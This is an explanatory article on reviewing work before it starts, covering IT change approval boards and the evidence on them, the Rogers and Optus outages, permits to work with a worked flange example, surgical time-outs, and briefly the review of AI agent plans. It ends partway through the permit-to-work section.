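# Approving work before it starts: IT change review, permits to work, surgical time-outs and AI agent plans

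## What a review before execution is meant to catch

A pre-execution review is a check of proposed work, made before the work starts by someone with the power to stop it. An IT department reviews a change to its payment system before an engineer applies it. A chemical plant reviews a welding job before anyone lights a torch, and a surgical team pauses before the first incision. The timing and the power both matter, because an inspector who arrives after the welding can only find the damage, and an adviser the welder can ignore may not prevent it. People who give AI systems tasks with real consequences now face a similar decision, because they can often see the system's planned steps before it takes any of them.

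### Three established practices

In IT, the proposal is a change ticket, written by the engineer or team that wants to change a system. It records the reason, risk, steps, timing and back-out plan (the steps that restore the earlier state if the work goes wrong). ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change broadly as adding, altering or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services", as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. Who approves a change depends on the risk. Under Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to the process, a designated change authority decides on normal changes. A change advisory board (CAB), a group mostly from outside the team making the change, may give expert advice on those with high impact. Routine low-risk changes are approved once in advance. Much of this came from the British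 government, whose Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency began a project on good IT practice in the mid-1980s, according to the University of Utah's *ITIL 4 history, guiding principles, and best practices*. The project's papers and books became ITIL, and a volume on this process, Stationery Office Books' *Change Management*, appeared in November 1989. IBM had described change as a managed process even earlier.

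Process plants use a permit to work, a signed document that sets out what hazardous work may go ahead, where, when and under which precautions. The maintenance crew or contractor doing the job usually requests it. In the system that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes, a responsible person assesses the work and checks safety at each stage. The workers also sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions, but their signature does not approve the work. Permits typically cover welding, entering a vessel, cutting into pipework that carries hazardous substances, and any work that requires isolating equipment from pressure, chemicals, electricity or other energy. The main British guidance is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems*, written for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries.

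The written certificate on which the permit to work is based is about a century old. The Ministry of Labour for Northern Ireland (1922) made a rule for tanks, stills, flues and other places in chemical works where someone might encounter dangerous gas. Before anyone went in, except to rescue somebody, a responsible person had to examine the place personally and certify in a book either that it was isolated, sealed and free from danger, or that it was not. *The Chemical Works Regulations, 1923*, from the Irish Minister of Industry and Commerce, contain the same rule. If the certificate was unfavourable, a worker could still enter, but only with breathing apparatus and, unless obstructions inside were likely to entangle it, a lifebelt on a rope, with a man outside whose sole duty was to keep watch and pull.

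By the time a surgical patient reaches the operating theatre, the proposal is already recorded in a booking, a consent form and a mark on the skin. The review is the time-out, a pause just before incision in which the surgical team confirms aloud the patient, site, procedure and expected problems. In its guidelines for safe surgery, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2009) recommends that the surgeon state the patient's name, the operation, and the side and site, and that the nurse and anaesthetist confirm them. No one from outside the team gives approval. A checklist coordinator, often a nurse, "can and should prevent the team from progressing" until it has dealt with each step, according to WHO's manual for the surgical safety checklist (2009).

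The surgical time-out was a response to operations on the wrong limb or organ. According to WHO, the Canadian Orthopaedic Association advised surgeons in 1994 to mark the incision site in permanent ink, and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons launched its "Sign Your Site" campaign in 1998. In 2003 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, drew up a Universal Protocol that combined repeated verification, marking and the time-out. O'Leary, the Commission's president, wrote in *The Universal Protocol* (2004) that the protocol formally started in July 2004 with the support of more than 50 professional organisations. WHO later made the time-out the second part of a three-part checklist for use in any country.

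These practices differ in how separate the reviewer should be from the work. Many IT departments require segregation of duties, which DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes as requiring someone other than the author to approve each change. In the operating theatre, surgeons help confirm their own plans. An outside reviewer is less likely to share the author's assumptions but also knows less about the job.

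### Four kinds of error

The faults that someone could find before work starts fall into four groups. Separating them is useful because a reviewer needs something different to find each kind.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The team has prepared the left knee, and the patient consented to surgery on the right | A separate record of what the work was for |
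| Missing precaution | A welder is about to cut open a drum that still holds flammable residue | A list of what this type of job requires |
| Conflict with other work, or a changed state | An engineer plans to restart a database while another team is copying data out of it | A current view of the site and of everyone else's jobs |
| A plan that would fail even if followed exactly | The crew will rely on a closed valve, and the valve leaks | Knowledge of how the equipment behaves |

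A review should catch a wrong target, where the work may be flawless but is done on the wrong patient, pump or server. Reviewers can catch this error only by comparing the proposal with a source that does not share its mistake. If the booking lists the wrong side, three people who each check only the booking will all miss the error. This is why WHO asks team members to verify independently and, where possible, with the patient awake. People can also misread a correct record. WHO advises surgeons against marking the site with a cross, because people have taken a cross to mean the place where they should not cut.

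A checklist is a good way to catch missing precautions, at least when somebody has met the hazard before. The surgical checklist includes whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. For plant maintenance, HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* names failure to isolate equipment or drain its lines as a possible source of major accidents. It also names failure to recognise the hazard, and a checklist is little help with that unless whoever wrote it had recognised the hazard.

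Conflicts are hard to catch because each proposal can be sound by itself. A reviewer who reads tickets one at a time, however carefully, will approve both the restart and the copying. HSE therefore advises plants to display their permits together in a systematic arrangement and to link related ones. Similarly, a proposal that was sound when someone approved it may no longer be sound if conditions have changed since then.

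A changed state and a bad plan can combine to cause an accident. *Some Significant Chemical Accidents*, Matheson's 1960 paper from the British Factory Inspectorate, describes four pans in a chemical works where the process gave off hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. A short duct joined each pan to a common main, and a fan on the main drew the fumes away. One pan stood idle for a small alteration. Workers had steamed and washed it, disconnected its other pipes and closed the valve on its duct. They then tested the air by leaving mice inside for an hour, and the mice showed no distress. A man went in, left after a few minutes for another job, and went back an hour later without a new test. The gas killed him. Two men tried to rescue him without breathing apparatus, and one of them also died.

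Investigators found that the belt had come off the fan and that the valve, though closed as far as it would go, was leaking slightly. The leak let no gas into the pan while the fan ran, so the test result was correct at the time, but conditions then changed. A second test before the second entry might have revealed the change. The deeper fault was relying on a closed valve for isolation. Comparing the plan with the plant line by line would not have exposed this fault, because the valve was closed as intended. A reviewer would have needed to know that closed valves leak. Matheson concluded that no other precaution can replace disconnecting the pipe and blanking it off.

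Sometimes the work itself changes the conditions that were checked. Matheson describes a tank used to extract iodine from seaweed that was ventilated for days until a test found its air safe. Two men then went in to clean out the sludge and disturbed a crust containing sulphides, which mixed with leftover acid and released hydrogen sulphide. Both men died. The test was accurate and recent, but it was done before the work began.

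### What a review does besides catching errors

Reviews also let people know what is about to happen. HSE calls permits a means of communication between site management, plant supervisors, operators and the people doing the work. DORA gives the CAB a continuing role in notifying teams and coordinating between them. At the time-out, team members who have not met introduce themselves by name and role, which has a good deal to do with whether a junior nurse will speak up later.

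A review also assigns responsibility, because a named person approves the work, and it leaves a record. DORA notes that compliance managers typically need evidence that someone authorised every change. An investigator will want to know who knew what. But a review can serve all these purposes without anyone having examined the work. For example, a ticket can reach the right people, carry a manager's name and satisfy an auditor, yet still list the wrong server address. The first of HSE's principles is that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe".

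A shared calendar might provide most of the benefit of a weekly review meeting without delaying work, if the main benefit is that teams hear about each other's plans. If the meeting is supposed to catch errors, someone should be able to name a few it has caught.

### The value of reviewing one item

For the error-catching part, a simple expression gives the expected value of reviewing a single item:

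value = p × d × L − c

Here p is the chance that the item is faulty, and d is the chance that the reviewer detects the fault in a faulty item. L is the loss avoided by catching the fault before the work starts, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay and any good work the reviewer wrongly sends back. L is smaller than the total damage if a later check would have limited that damage. A faulty setting that an engineer can reverse in two minutes has a small L, even if such faults are common, while removing the wrong kidney has an enormous L.

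In this invented example, a company reviews every change to its booking system. One change in fifty is faulty (p = 0.02), and a fault that goes live costs £20,000 (L). The reviewer finds half of the faults (d = 0.5), and each review costs £100 in time and delay (c). Each review is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £20,000 − £100, or £100. If the reviewer finds only one fault in ten, each review loses £60 (£40 − £100), even though the meetings, forms and signatures look the same. The review breaks even when the reviewer finds a quarter of the faults (d = c ÷ (p × L) = 0.25).

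The answer can depend on d, which is the hardest term to know. Past incidents give some idea of L, and timesheets and queues give some idea of c. But p and d are hard to separate, because the failures people see are only the faults that the reviewer missed. If authors repair whatever the reviewer catches, those failures make up p × (1 − d) of all items. If 10 out of 1,000 changes fail, for example, it could be that 2% were faulty and the reviewer caught half, or that 1% were faulty and the reviewer caught none.

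Counting rejections separates these cases only roughly. Nobody runs a rejected plan to see whether it would have failed, so some sound plans will be counted as catches. A missed fault is counted only if it causes trouble and somebody traces the trouble back to it. A year with no rejections could mean that authors were careful or that the reviewer had stopped reading. An organisation cannot measure d directly unless it plants faults on purpose.

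The value of d also depends on the kind of error. The same reviewer may almost always notice a wrong patient but almost never a leaking valve. A fuller formula would sum p × d × L over all kinds of error and subtract c once. It would still omit the review's effect on the people who propose the work. If they expect hard questions, they may prepare better, which lowers p, but they may prepare worse if they expect the reviewer to find their mistakes.

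### AI agents and their plans

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or changing files, over many steps. An agent asked to delete old customer records might search a database, write a script, do a trial run and then delete the records. An agent plan is the list of steps the agent proposes, shown to a reviewer before it takes them. Review comes before execution because the actions have effects outside the conversation and some are hard to undo, so checking only the finished result is too late. All four kinds of error can occur: the agent may use the live database instead of the test copy, skip a backup, interfere with a colleague's work, or follow a method that cannot separate old records from current ones. The arithmetic of review also applies, but on a larger scale, because an agent can produce plans faster than anyone can read them.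 Roles are also less settled than in a plant or an operating theatre. The person who approves the plan is often the person who set the task, and may have less information than the agent about how the system works.

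## Approving a change to a live IT system

A live system is one that customers or staff are using while engineers work on it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, studied 23 of them and found that the average firm made 35,000 IT changes in 2019, or nearly a hundred a day (*Implementing Technology Change*, 2021). Nobody can examine that many proposals carefully, so a change process is largely a way of deciding which changes get attention, and from whom.

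### From ticket to back-out

The engineer who wants the change starts by writing a ticket. The example below is for an invented company that takes hotel bookings. Its booking team wants to record when guests will arrive, which means adding a column to the live database and installing a new version of the website that fills in that column.

| Entry | What the engineer wrote |
|---|---|
| Change | Add guests' arrival time to bookings |
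| Requested by | Engineer, booking team |
| Systems | Database bookings-live-1; the six web servers that use it |
| Reason | Hotels want arrival times so that they can staff reception |
| Risk | Medium. A fault could stop new bookings, about 40 an hour at that time of night |
| Route | Normal change: one peer reviewer and the database owner |
| Steps | 1. Confirm the server name. 2. Add an empty column. 3. Install website version 8.3 on one web server and watch it for 15 minutes. 4. Install it on the other five |
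| Testing | Step 2 took four minutes on a full copy of the database. Version 8.3 passed the automated tests |
| Timing | Tuesday, 02:00 to 04:00. Finance has agreed to move its nightly export from 02:30 to 04:30 |
| Back-out plan | Reinstall version 8.2 on all web servers (15 minutes). Leave the new column, which 8.2 ignores. Do not restore the backup |
| Back out if | More than 1% of bookings fail over five minutes, or step 4 is unfinished at 03:40 |
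| Check afterwards | Make one booking with an arrival time and one without. Compare bookings per hour with last Tuesday |
| Result | (blank until the work is over) |

Most of these entries give a reviewer something to check against another source. The full server name matters because test and live databases often have almost the same name. The deadline of 03:40 leaves 20 minutes before the window closes, enough for the 15-minute back-out and a five-minute margin. The warning about the backup is there to prevent a common mistake, because restoring last night's copy of the database would also erase every booking made since. If the author had written only "revert the change", the box would have been filled in without giving the reviewer anything to check.

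The change then gets a risk rating, which combines how likely the change is to fail with how much harm a failure would do. In many organisations, the author answers set questions and a formula calculates the rating. The questions might cover how many people use the system, whether anyone has tested the back-out plan, and whether the team has made this kind of change before. The rating determines how much review the change gets. A low rating may save the author a week of waiting, which gives authors a reason to rate their own work as low-risk.

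The rating helps decide which route the change takes. Standard changes are routine changes that someone has approved in advance. For example, an engineer who renews a website's security certificate with a fixed script records each renewal but doesn't wait for approval. A normal change goes through the whole process. The FCA describes major changes as normal changes with high risk or high impact, which usually need approval from management and a CAB.

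An emergency change cannot wait, perhaps because a system is down or attackers are already using a security hole. One senior person might approve it by telephone, and the engineer completes the ticket the next day. Emergencies made up 3–5% of changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. The regulator saw a link with old technology, which breaks more often. Engineers may also use the emergency route to avoid a queue. DORA recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too, which would remove that temptation.

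About 1.5% of emergency changes in the sample caused a new incident, slightly below the 1.6% for all changes. This is weak evidence that a shortened review is safe. The FCA points out that an incident is often already open when an engineer makes an emergency change, so further trouble may not be recorded as a new incident. Engineers may also take more care when they know the system is fragile.

### Who reviews, and when the work runs

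In peer review, a colleague who knows the system reads the code or commands, asks questions and records an approval. This reviewer can see that a command is wrong. A change advisory board (CAB) usually works from the ticket, and may meet weekly or fortnightly to question the people proposing changes. Its members might come from operations, security, networks and the business, so they have a better chance than the colleague of knowing about conflicts, such as the payroll team needing the same server on Tuesday.

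Segregation of duties, the rule that the author may not be the only approver, applies to both. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes, since a programmer who could write and approve a change to the payroll system could secretly raise their own pay. Many organisations satisfy the rule by having a board or a senior manager approve changes, but DORA says peer review can satisfy it too, provided the team's development platform records the reviews, comments and approvals. The platform should reject approval by the author. It should also cancel a colleague's approval if the author edits the change afterwards, so that the version that runs is the one the colleague approved.

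The rule guarantees only that a second person was involved, so two engineers can comply with it by approving each other's work without checking it carefully.

Someone then has to add the change to a shared calendar. Most organisations set maintenance windows, usually at night, and forbid risky work at busy times such as the end of the financial year. The scheduler looks for other changes to the same system and to anything that depends on it, which is how the hotel company would have found the finance export. Some changes will be missing from the calendar. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track their suppliers' changes, even though changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents that financial firms reported to the regulator in 2019.

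During the work, the engineer follows the steps and watches for the back-out conditions. If the new version is installed on one server first, a fault would affect only about a sixth of customers. Some changes, such as deleting records or sending a million emails, have no real back-out. Catching a fault in one of these beforehand avoids a larger loss (L in the formula for the value of a review), so the reviewer has more reason to insist on a trial run.

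Afterwards the engineer records the result and closes the ticket. If the change failed, the team should work out which earlier step could have caught the fault. A standard change that fails should lose its advance approval until somebody understands why it failed.

### What surveys found about outside approval

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA's surveys. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used them to test whether the way an organisation approves changes correlates with how well it delivers software. The survey distinguished four arrangements. Some teams needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or CAB, for every change to a live system. Others needed approval only for high-risk changes, relied on peer review, or had no approval process.

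The researchers compared these arrangements on four measures of performance, all reported by survey respondents. Lead time is how long finished code takes to reach live use, and deployment frequency is how often a team releases changes. Restore time is how long the team takes to bring a service back after a failure. Change failure rate is the share of changes that cause a fault needing repair or reversal.

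Teams that needed external approval were slower to deliver, released less often and took longer to restore service, and their change failure rate was no better or worse. Teams with peer review or no approval process had better delivery performance. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that approval by an outside body was "worse than having no change approval process at all", and recommended peer review within the team, backed by automated tests that reject bad changes.

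DORA returned to the question a year later in *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) used six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals to test whether a more formal approval process went with fewer failures. They "found no evidence to support this hypothesis", in a passage that Redgate, a database software company, quotes. They also proposed a way that approvals might do harm, which their data supported. If each release needs a slow approval, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

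The same survey found that teams performed better when their members understood the approval process, meaning that they knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting through them in reasonable time. An organisation that cannot abolish its board this year could take the easier step of explaining what the board requires.

### How far to trust the finding

The slower delivery is easy to believe because changes have to wait for the board to meet. If the board meets every two weeks and changes become ready at random times, the average wait is a week. The finding that approval had no relation to the failure rate is more surprising, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

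Respondents estimated their own failure rates by choosing from bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%. The average failure rate in the FCA's sample, taken from firms' records, was 1.6%. A board could have halved failures from 4% to 2% without changing the band a respondent chose. The survey could detect large differences between troubled and healthy teams, but it was poorly suited to organisations whose failures were already rare. The same person also described both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated with the board may have judged everything else more negatively.

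A harder problem is that the surveys were cross-sectional. They compared different organisations at one time and did not follow any of them as they introduced or dropped a board. Suppose one group of companies has a failure rate of 20%, sets up boards in response and cuts the rate to 15%. A second group has always had a rate of 15%, so never set up boards. A survey taken now would show 15% in both groups and no correlation between boards and failure rates, although the boards prevented a quarter of the first group's failures.

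This reversal of cause and effect is plausible, and DORA's own guidance supports it, warning that organisations often respond to instability by adding heavier approvals. DORA thinks this makes matters worse by lengthening delays and enlarging batches of changes, and that may be right. But if failing organisations tend to add boards, comparing organisations with and without boards cannot by itself show what effect the boards had. Old technology could also distort the comparison, since a bank with a forty-year-old payments system may have frequent failures, slow releases and a cautious board all because of the system's age.

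The batch result also needs careful interpretation, because part of it is arithmetic. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release that combines ten of them has about an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The failure rate per release is about nine times as high, although the engineers have made no more mistakes. The real disadvantage of batching is that it makes recovery harder. Engineers have ten changes to search for the fault, and backing out the release removes nine good changes along with the bad one. That would help explain why teams with outside approval take longer to restore service.

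None of this shows that boards reduce failures. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants to require board approval for every change, because the delay is certain and nobody has found that benefit.

*The New Change Management*, by the market research company Forrester, partly defends the older practice. It found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, meaning that systems were working more of the time. But organisations that sent every change to a CAB had no better availability, business results or change failure rate. Organisations moving to agile methods, which deliver software in short cycles, were particularly likely to see their change process as essential for coordination.

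The reported correlation between effective change management and availability may be largely circular, because managers may have judged effectiveness partly by whether systems stayed up. The result about sending everything to a board doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with DORA's. Forrester also disputes the claim that *Accelerate* disproved change management. It argues that the book compared centralised with decentralised approval, and that any team that counts its failed changes already has a change process. A team can drop the approval meeting and still manage changes by keeping the ticket, the calendar and the back-out plan.

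Regulation does not rule out fast delivery, though some managers argue that it leaves them no choice but to move slowly. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* found high performers in heavily regulated industries as well as unregulated ones.

DORA's recent work has concentrated on AI, which affects change review mainly by increasing the number of changes. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and described AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and faults. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to more changes passing through organisations that lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. More changes also leave a review board less time for each one. A board that meets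 for two hours has four minutes per ticket if it considers 30, but only two if programmers with AI tools submit 60.

### What firms' own records show

The FCA's review has the advantage over these surveys of using figures from firms' change and incident records. It covered more than a million changes but only 23 firms, so comparisons between types of firm rest on small numbers.

Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. The FCA said this raised questions about whether boards worked as a check, and suggested that many acted more like flight control, directing traffic. A high approval rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a board is failing as a check, because the board may have authors correct their tickets before it votes. Still, a board that never rejects or alters a proposed change has prevented no failures, even if it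 coordinates the work well.

Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time (2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes), more than twice the rate for all changes, despite the extra scrutiny. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Firms select major changes for scrutiny because they are dangerous, so the higher rate doesn't show that scrutiny was useless, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the boards.

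The review agrees with DORA on release size. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had a higher change success rate, a score combining how often changes caused incidents, how severe and how long the incidents were, and whether customers noticed. Among firms that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment. These firms also tended to have less legacy technology, so release size may not fully explain the higher success rate.

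Two other findings fit the case against formal process less well. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had proportionately fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, an approach that joins development and operations and often favours frequent automated releases, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA warned that its sample was too small to draw a definite conclusion about DevOps. The governance finding has the same weakness as the surveys, because a bad year may have led a firm to change its arrangements.

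### Rogers: a rating that fell with each success

Two telecommunications failures show how particular faults get past review, which is hard to see from averages. In both cases, the risk rating kept the change from being examined more closely.

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian operator, lost their mobile, internet and telephone services. Many could not call the emergency number. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, traced the failure to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Staff tidying the configuration deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass traffic between customers and the centre of the network. Without the filter, these routers sent the core routers far more routing information than they could process. The core routers had no overload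 limit and crashed within minutes.

Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high-risk. The company's algorithm counted the success of earlier phases in favour of later ones, so it rated later changes as medium-risk and the one that deleted the filter as low-risk. The low rating meant that staff could make the change without extra scrutiny, approval from higher up or a laboratory test. A separate audit of the change also missed the error. Xona Partners found that the rating went against industry practice, which treats a change to this kind of filter as high-risk and requires a laboratory test.

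The algorithm made two mistakes that a person could easily make too. First, it treated a short run of successes as strong evidence. If each phase had a one-in-ten chance of failing, five in a row would still succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This calculation also assumes that the phases were alike, and success at one task may be little evidence of success at a different one. Second, it lowered the whole rating because of past success. A good record is some evidence about how likely the next change is to fail, but it doesn't reduce the damage if that change disables the core of a national network.

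The same case shows how a back-out can fail. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its incident team suspected two tickets. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, but the fault was in the distribution routers. They also could not read the error logs, because the network they used to reach the equipment ran over the one that had crashed. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. A reviewer who knew nothing about routing could have asked how engineers would reach the equipment to reverse the change if the network went down.

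### Optus: three reviews of the wrong procedure

On 18 September 2025 a failure at the Australian operator Optus blocked calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, for almost 14 hours. Only 150 of 605 attempted calls connected. Manekar and Lahiri (2025), in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*, reported that two of the failed calls resulted in deaths. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive, who found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. The Australian regulator sued Optus in July 2026, according to SBS News' *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls* (2026).

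The work was a routine firewall upgrade. The six previous upgrades of this kind of firewall had not involved isolating the equipment from the network. This time an Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate it, "to err on the side of caution", according to an account of Schott's findings republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. Isolation is safe only if engineers first divert the traffic. The change request included an instruction for Nokia to lock the gateway, but no clear instruction to divert traffic. Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that lacked the diversion step, although a newer one had been in use at the same site weeks before. When the gateway closed, ordinary calls were rerouted but most emergency calls were not.

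Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure, and none of them noticed the missing step. People who read the same document do not catch faults independently, particularly when the fault is an omission and every line on the page is correct. Three reviewers who each catch half of all faults can therefore miss more than the one in eight they would miss if their chances of catching each fault were independent. The engineers needed something to compare the procedure with, such as the newer procedure or the record of the last upgrade, either of which might have prompted them to ask why this job was different.

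Nokia had also rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", which Schott considered unjustified. The rating allowed the change to bypass a deeper engineering review. The change also bypassed the senior CAB because nobody had marked the firewall as a high-risk asset. It is unknown whether that board would have found the missing step.

Schott blamed the mistakes on carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about Schott's review, argues that this explains very little. The engineer followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and approved. The review did not establish why they chose it, or what the three reviewers were looking at when they approved it. These criticisms are fair, because anyone hoping to improve peer review would want to know whether the reviewers had ten minutes or two hours, and whether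 they had the earlier procedure in front of them.

The checks after the change failed too. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia ignored them because it assumed, correctly, that the planned work had caused them. Engineers checking the result missed a rise in failed calls. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to certain states. The outage might have lasted only minutes if the ticket had required a specific check, such as placing a test emergency call through the affected region by an arranged method. Optus tested emergency calls only after an ambulance service reported the problem that afternoon.

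### Choosing between a board, peers and advance approval

Peer review with automated tests is the best default for most software changes. The reviewer understands the code, the wait is short, and small changes are easy to read and reverse. Tests repeat the same checks every time, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Reviewers who work with the author may share the author's assumptions, and at Optus adding more colleagues to the review did not help.

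A board is worth convening for the few changes that affect several teams, that nobody can easily reverse, or that require a decision from senior people, such as whether to risk downtime to meet a legal deadline. DORA wants the CAB to weigh in on decisions of this last kind, but warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A board meant to find technical faults needs members who can find them. Participants in the FCA's workshops recommended choosing members carefully and including specialists on both the technology and the business.

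The formula from the previous section can show how the cost of a fault affects whether a board pays for itself. In this invented example, 2% of changes are faulty and peer reviewers catch half of the faults, so 1% of changes are still faulty when they reach the board. The board costs £150 per change in time and delay. If a fault costs £20,000, the expected loss is £200 per change (0.01 × £20,000). To break even, the board would have to catch three-quarters of the faults that the peers missed, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. If a fault costs £2 million, the expected loss is £20,000 per change, and the board breaks even by catching fewer than one in a hundred of the remaining faults.

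Advance approval suits work that is frequent, well understood and easy to reverse. Its main contribution to safety may be that it frees reviewers to spend their time elsewhere. The approval should cover an exact procedure on named types of equipment, and it should lapse if an engineer departs from that procedure, even for what looks like extra caution. The Optus upgrade illustrates the danger, though it may not have been a standard change. By adding a precaution, the engineer turned a familiar job into a different one.

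Someone other than the change's author should confirm its risk rating, because a wrong rating can let a dangerous change through with a lighter review. The reviewer can first consider the worst thing the change could do, and only then the team's record. Certain types of change, such as edits to a network's core routing, can have a fixed high rating, however many earlier changes have succeeded. For most tickets, checking the rating will take no more than a minute.

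## Issuing, working under and closing a permit to work

Much of the checking under a permit to work happens at the equipment, shortly before the job and while it is under way, because some mistakes cannot be reversed. Fitters who open a pipe full of toxic gas cannot undo the release, whereas engineers can often reverse a faulty software change within minutes.

HSE's 2005 *Guidance on permit-to-work systems*, usually known as HSG250, focuses on paper systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Permit to Work* (2026) sets rules for Britain's armed forces, civilian defence staff and contractors. It refers readers to HSG250 and makes many of the usual practices compulsory.

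Two people carry most of the responsibility. The issuer assesses and authorises the job, and the person in charge supervises the crew. The Ministry forbids one person to hold both roles on the same job. It also requires a second authoriser to countersign high-hazard work.

### Which jobs need a permit

Under the Ministry's rules, a job needs a permit if the risk is still high after someone has assessed the job and worked out a safe method. The Ministry also advises using permits when different trades or contractors must coordinate to avoid endangering each other.

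Requiring a permit for every job causes problems. Riley and Weyman (1995), in *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms*, interviewed 50 fitters, supervisors and managers at 19 British companies with small or medium-sized chemical plants. Five of the companies required a permit for every job, even changing a light bulb. The researchers warned that workers would come to see such a system as an obstruction, and suggested written procedures for routine work. IT departments use standard changes for the same reason.

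Skipping a necessary permit can be worse. HSE cites a case in which an employee knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the operator's breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air.

### A permit for opening a flange

A flange is a bolted joint between two lengths of pipe, sealed by a gasket between the faces. In this invented example, a refinery wants to replace a worn flange gasket on a pipe that has carried hydrogen sulphide. The permit's fields mostly follow the form that the Ministry of Defence (2026) publishes with its rules.

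| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permit and validity | No. 418, Tuesday, 09:30 to 12:30 |
| Location and equipment | Gas treatment unit, line 207, flange F-12. Yellow tag on the flange; sketch attached |
| Work | Open F-12, replace the gasket, close and tighten. Open no other joint |
| Hazards | Hydrogen sulphide left in the pipe; trapped pressure; scale that can catch fire in air |
| Isolation | Metal plates S1 and S2 block the pipe on either side of F-12. Permit 421 also relies on S2 |
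| Gas test | Hydrogen sulphide, limit 1 part per million. Reading 0 at 09:15. Expires 10:15; re-test hourly |
| Precautions | Breathing apparatus until a test at the open joint is clear; barriers; second fitter standing by; scale kept wet |
| Emergency | Nearest alarm, escape route upwind, rescue team on site |
| Related permits | 411, fitting the plates (closed). 421, compressor repair. 423, welding in the next bay, stopped until F-12 is closed |
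| Hold point 1, before issue | Issuer and person in charge have seen both plates and a zero pressure reading |
| Hold point 2, before the first bolt | Person in charge and second fitter have matched the tag to the permit and found the gas test in date |
| Hold point 3, before the nuts come off | Person in charge has seen the seal break with no continuing flow |
| Hold point 4, before plate S2 comes out | Issuer has confirmed that permit 421 is closed and F-12 has passed a leak test |

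A hold point is a stage at which work must stop until a named person has checked a stated condition. Signing the permit clears only the first of the four hold points.

A permit needs to describe the work precisely enough for a stranger to find the right joint. Riley and Weyman saw permits that gave the location as something like "east side of building B" and the job as "maintenance work". A fitter could open almost anything under such a permit without breaking its terms. A few sites used maps or diagrams, which the researchers recommended.

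Issuers should identify hazards before choosing precautions, but many companies' forms left out the first step. Riley and Weyman collected sample permits from each site and found that 95% of the 19 companies had a space for precautions, but only 20%, or about four, had one for identifying hazards. Issuers often did that step in their heads. If a permit lists breathing apparatus but no hazard, a reader cannot tell whether the issuer considered scale that might catch fire. The survey covered only forms, so it did not measure how often issuers overlooked a hazard. Its sample was also small, and it is three decades old.

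Some issuers also specified protective equipment out of habit, writing "gloves and goggles" on every permit without much thought about the hazards. Others asked for more protection than the job needed, possibly to avoid blame.

### Isolating the pipe and proving it

Operators have to make a pipe safe before anyone opens it. UKOPA's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2004), a consultation draft by a working group from industry, trade unions and HSE, divides the job into eight stages. They start with identifying hazards and choosing an isolation method, continue with installing the isolation, emptying the pipe and testing, and end with the work itself and reinstating the plant.

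Closing a valve is the quickest way to isolate equipment, but valves can leak, as the deaths in Matheson's account showed. Positive isolation separates the equipment completely. Workers either remove a section of pipe or bolt a solid metal plate, called a spade, into a joint. The draft says new plants should have facilities for positive isolation of highly toxic fluids, and it requires a very high standard of physical isolation before anyone enters a vessel.

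To fit a spade, somebody has to open a joint while valves are still holding back the gas. In the example, operators first close two valves on each side of the section and open a small bleed between each pair, so that any gas leaking past the first valve escapes to a safe place. They then vent the section and flush it with nitrogen. Fitters in breathing apparatus insert the spades under permit 411. The gasket crew's work under permit 418 is safer partly because the fitters have already taken the greater risk.

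Someone then has to prove that the isolation works. A pressure gauge can show whether gas is building up between the spades, and a sample from the vent can show what the remaining gas contains. Neither test is much use in the wrong place. For example, a blocked vent may show no pressure while the pipe behind it is still full, so the issuer should know that the vent is clear.

UKOPA's draft describes a worker who began to remove a drain plug, believing the isolation was complete. The plug blew off. The valve was an unusual type that was open when its handles were at 90 degrees, the position in which most valves are closed. A second person looking only at the handles could easily have made the same mistake, but a pressure test would have had a good chance of revealing it.

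### Visiting the site, issuing and accepting

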